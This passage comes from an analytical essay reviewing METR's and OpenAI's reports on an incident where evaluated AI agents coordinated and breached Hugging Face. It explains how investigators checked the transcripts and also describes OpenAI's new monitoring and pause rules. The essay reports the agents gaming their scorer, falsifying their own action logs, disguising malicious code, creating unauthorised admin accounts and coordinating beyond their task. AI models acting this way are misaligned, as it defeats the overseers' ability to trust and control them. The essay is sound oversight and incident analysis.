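METR concludes that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. One of the 100 sampled messages was untraced, which puts the 95% upper bound on the missing share at about 4.7%, so the sample only just supports "over 95%". The transcripts covered a smaller share of the agents' actions, a bit over 90%, because some stopped early or had gaps where an agent's container (its separate working environment) had been reset.

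Checking a collection of records this way takes little effort, and here it revealed a serious gap that the investigators could not have seen by reading the 285 transcripts more carefully. Other investigators could do the same whenever they have two records of the same events.

Even after the check, the transcripts covered only agents that had come into contact with the board, and left out the tens of thousands that had not. The team could describe how agents joined the attack, but could not compare them with agents that had the same tasks and never found the board.

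### Rebuilding the order of events

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. To estimate these, the team looked for moments when an agent had seen the correct time, for example after running a command that displays the date, and spaced the steps between those moments evenly. If an agent saw the time at 10:00 and again ten steps later at 10:30, the fourth step would be dated 10:12.

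To test this method, the team hid known times one by one and estimated them from the others. In about 139,000 such cases, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. The test overstated the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster, and estimation is easiest within clusters. As a further check, OpenAI supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes.

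That is accurate enough to follow the growth of the attack from hour to hour, but less reliable for deciding which of two agents had an idea first. For instance, one agent seemed to have tampered with its transcript before the message board existed, but the investigators concluded that this was probably their own error.

### AI analysts and their mistakes

Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. If each had only one million, or about 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for one transcript and more than 30 years of full-time work for all 1,300. The team therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and checked selected passages by hand.

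These AI analysts made several kinds of mistake:

- **Missing data.** One left out a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and the investigators did not realise this for some time.
- **Invented findings.** Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
- **Excessive sympathy.** The analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described how an agent had submitted malicious code with an innocent-looking label, but failed to make clear that this was deceptive.
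- **Missed behaviour.** An early search for deception did not pick up that agents had falsified the record of some of their actions. A later search found at least 96 transcripts with clear evidence of this, but still overlooked at least one known case.
- **False positives.** The search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten results, of which only three to six were real.

The estimates also depended on how a search was worded. Under a strict definition, about 20% of agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, compared with around 50% in earlier estimates that used a looser definition.

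The analysts also ran on one of the two models that had taken part in the incident. METR found no case of an analyst lying, but it could not rule this out and was not confident that it would have noticed. Using a model from another developer would reduce this worry but would not remove ordinary errors. An operator should therefore also hide a few known events among the transcripts and count how many the analysts find, to get at least a rough measure of what they miss.

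METR believes that a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible at this speed without AI. I think both are right. The coverage check and the approximate times are fairly reliable because the team could compare them with known answers. Claims about how often agents reasoned in a certain way are less reliable because they depend on an analyst's reading of text that even the investigators found hard to interpret.

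### What the agents were trying to get

The two reports give different reasons for the agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI describes a form of reward hacking in which the agents were looking for the solutions to their tasks. METR and Redwood Research found that, within hours of the main board's start, agents had worked out how to produce a correct flag for any task. But the agents expected the scorer, the software that marks their answers, to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. On this account, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

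METR's evidence comes from an AI analyst that read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Useful credentials or infrastructure in general | 66 |
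| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have had both of the first two motives, because 97 and 89 add up to 186. The reports are therefore closer than they first appear. When the analyst had to choose each agent's main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR says these two were often hard to tell apart and that it did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

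The sample also covers agents that joined several hours after the first successful break-in and may have had different aims from those that started it. The search for Hugging Face credentials began when the agent that founded the board wanted to see a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar test. Seeing the dataset could have helped with either aim.

On the present evidence, METR's explanation is the better one for most of the agents, since they had little need to steal answers they could already produce. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. However, their instructions said that any approach other than the intended one would fail. If METR's explanation is right, this warning, which was meant to discourage cheating, may have given the agents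 a reason to hide it.

An experiment could test this explanation by telling half of the agents in an isolated copy of the system that the scorer checks only the flag, and the other half that it reads the whole transcript. If METR is right, the first group should submit their flags and stop, while the second should keep looking for information about the scorer. If both groups search equally hard for solutions, OpenAI's explanation would be more plausible. The result would affect the choice of fix, because hiding the answers more securely does little about an agent that already has them.

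The reports also seem to conflict on the reliability of the logs. OpenAI says it saw attempts to manipulate the record of tool use, but none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found falsified results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it, although all were small and obvious tests. Both statements could be true if they refer to different logs, but neither report explains this.

### Criticism of OpenAI's account

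In the *Fortune* article *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) emphasised that OpenAI had not known about the breach until a week after it happened, and judged its monitoring inadequate. She also noted that the company had not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. OpenAI's report contained no code and left out the examples of agents' messages that its staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. Forlini found the report notably less technical than Hugging Face's July account.

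Omitting the prompt is a serious flaw. METR describes the instructions in general terms, but outsiders need the full wording to replay the situation, because small changes in wording can have large effects. The lack of technical detail about the break-in is easier to defend, since publishing those details could help attackers.

Forlini also describes the attack as an elaborate cover-up. That fits what METR found about the scorer, but readers could take it to mean that the agents were mainly hiding from people. In its searches, METR frequently found agents reasoning about how to get past automated checks, but found only rare, weak signs that they were trying to avoid human detection. Its AI analysts may have missed stronger cases.

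I think a bigger weakness is that nobody independent has checked OpenAI's account of its own decisions. METR and Redwood Research did not examine the company's response, and they saw only one transcript from before 6 July. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help confirm its main findings, but has not explained what happened to the observation in late May or why staff let the run continue on 27 June. Other operators could learn most from those two decisions. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

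METR's investigators also disclosed their concern that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. They say this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. A standing agreement to allow investigations, made before any incident, would reduce this concern.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first dealt with the models and systems involved. On 20 July its responders disabled 311 parts of the store that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July the company had reported that all work with the prototype's model family was shut down, but on 29 July it found a little-used copy still running and stopped it. To stop a model quickly, an operator needs an up-to-date list of every place the model is running.

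The report of 26 August announced broader changes, some of them still in progress:

- High-risk runs lose all direct and indirect access to the internet, apart from a controlled service with saved pages where a task needs it. Separate controls enforce this, so that one failure should not be enough to let an agent out.
- Automated monitors read the chains of thought and actions of frontier models during training and evaluation, where previously they had concentrated on internal coding work. The aim is to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem.
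- If staff who receive an urgent alert cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
- New tools will let responders stop every evaluation of a given type at once.
- A new procedure will list the behaviours that staff must report to more senior people, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and will state who can order a pause.

The rule about pausing most directly addresses what went wrong on 27 June. The responders had established that the alert was real, and they used their own judgement in deciding to continue the run. Under the new rule, the run should stop by default. The reporting procedure would also make leaders more likely to learn of a message board before deciding how to repair the store.

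OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is believable because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so catching the same incident is an easy test. A harder test would be to run the monitor on the records from May, when there were only a few notes about missing files, and on incidents its designers have not seen.

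The number of false alarms matters just as much. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of runs as urgent, an evaluation with 20,000 agents would produce 200 false alerts, each with a 30-minute deadline. Staff could not investigate that many properly. OpenAI has published the deadline but not the false-alarm rate.
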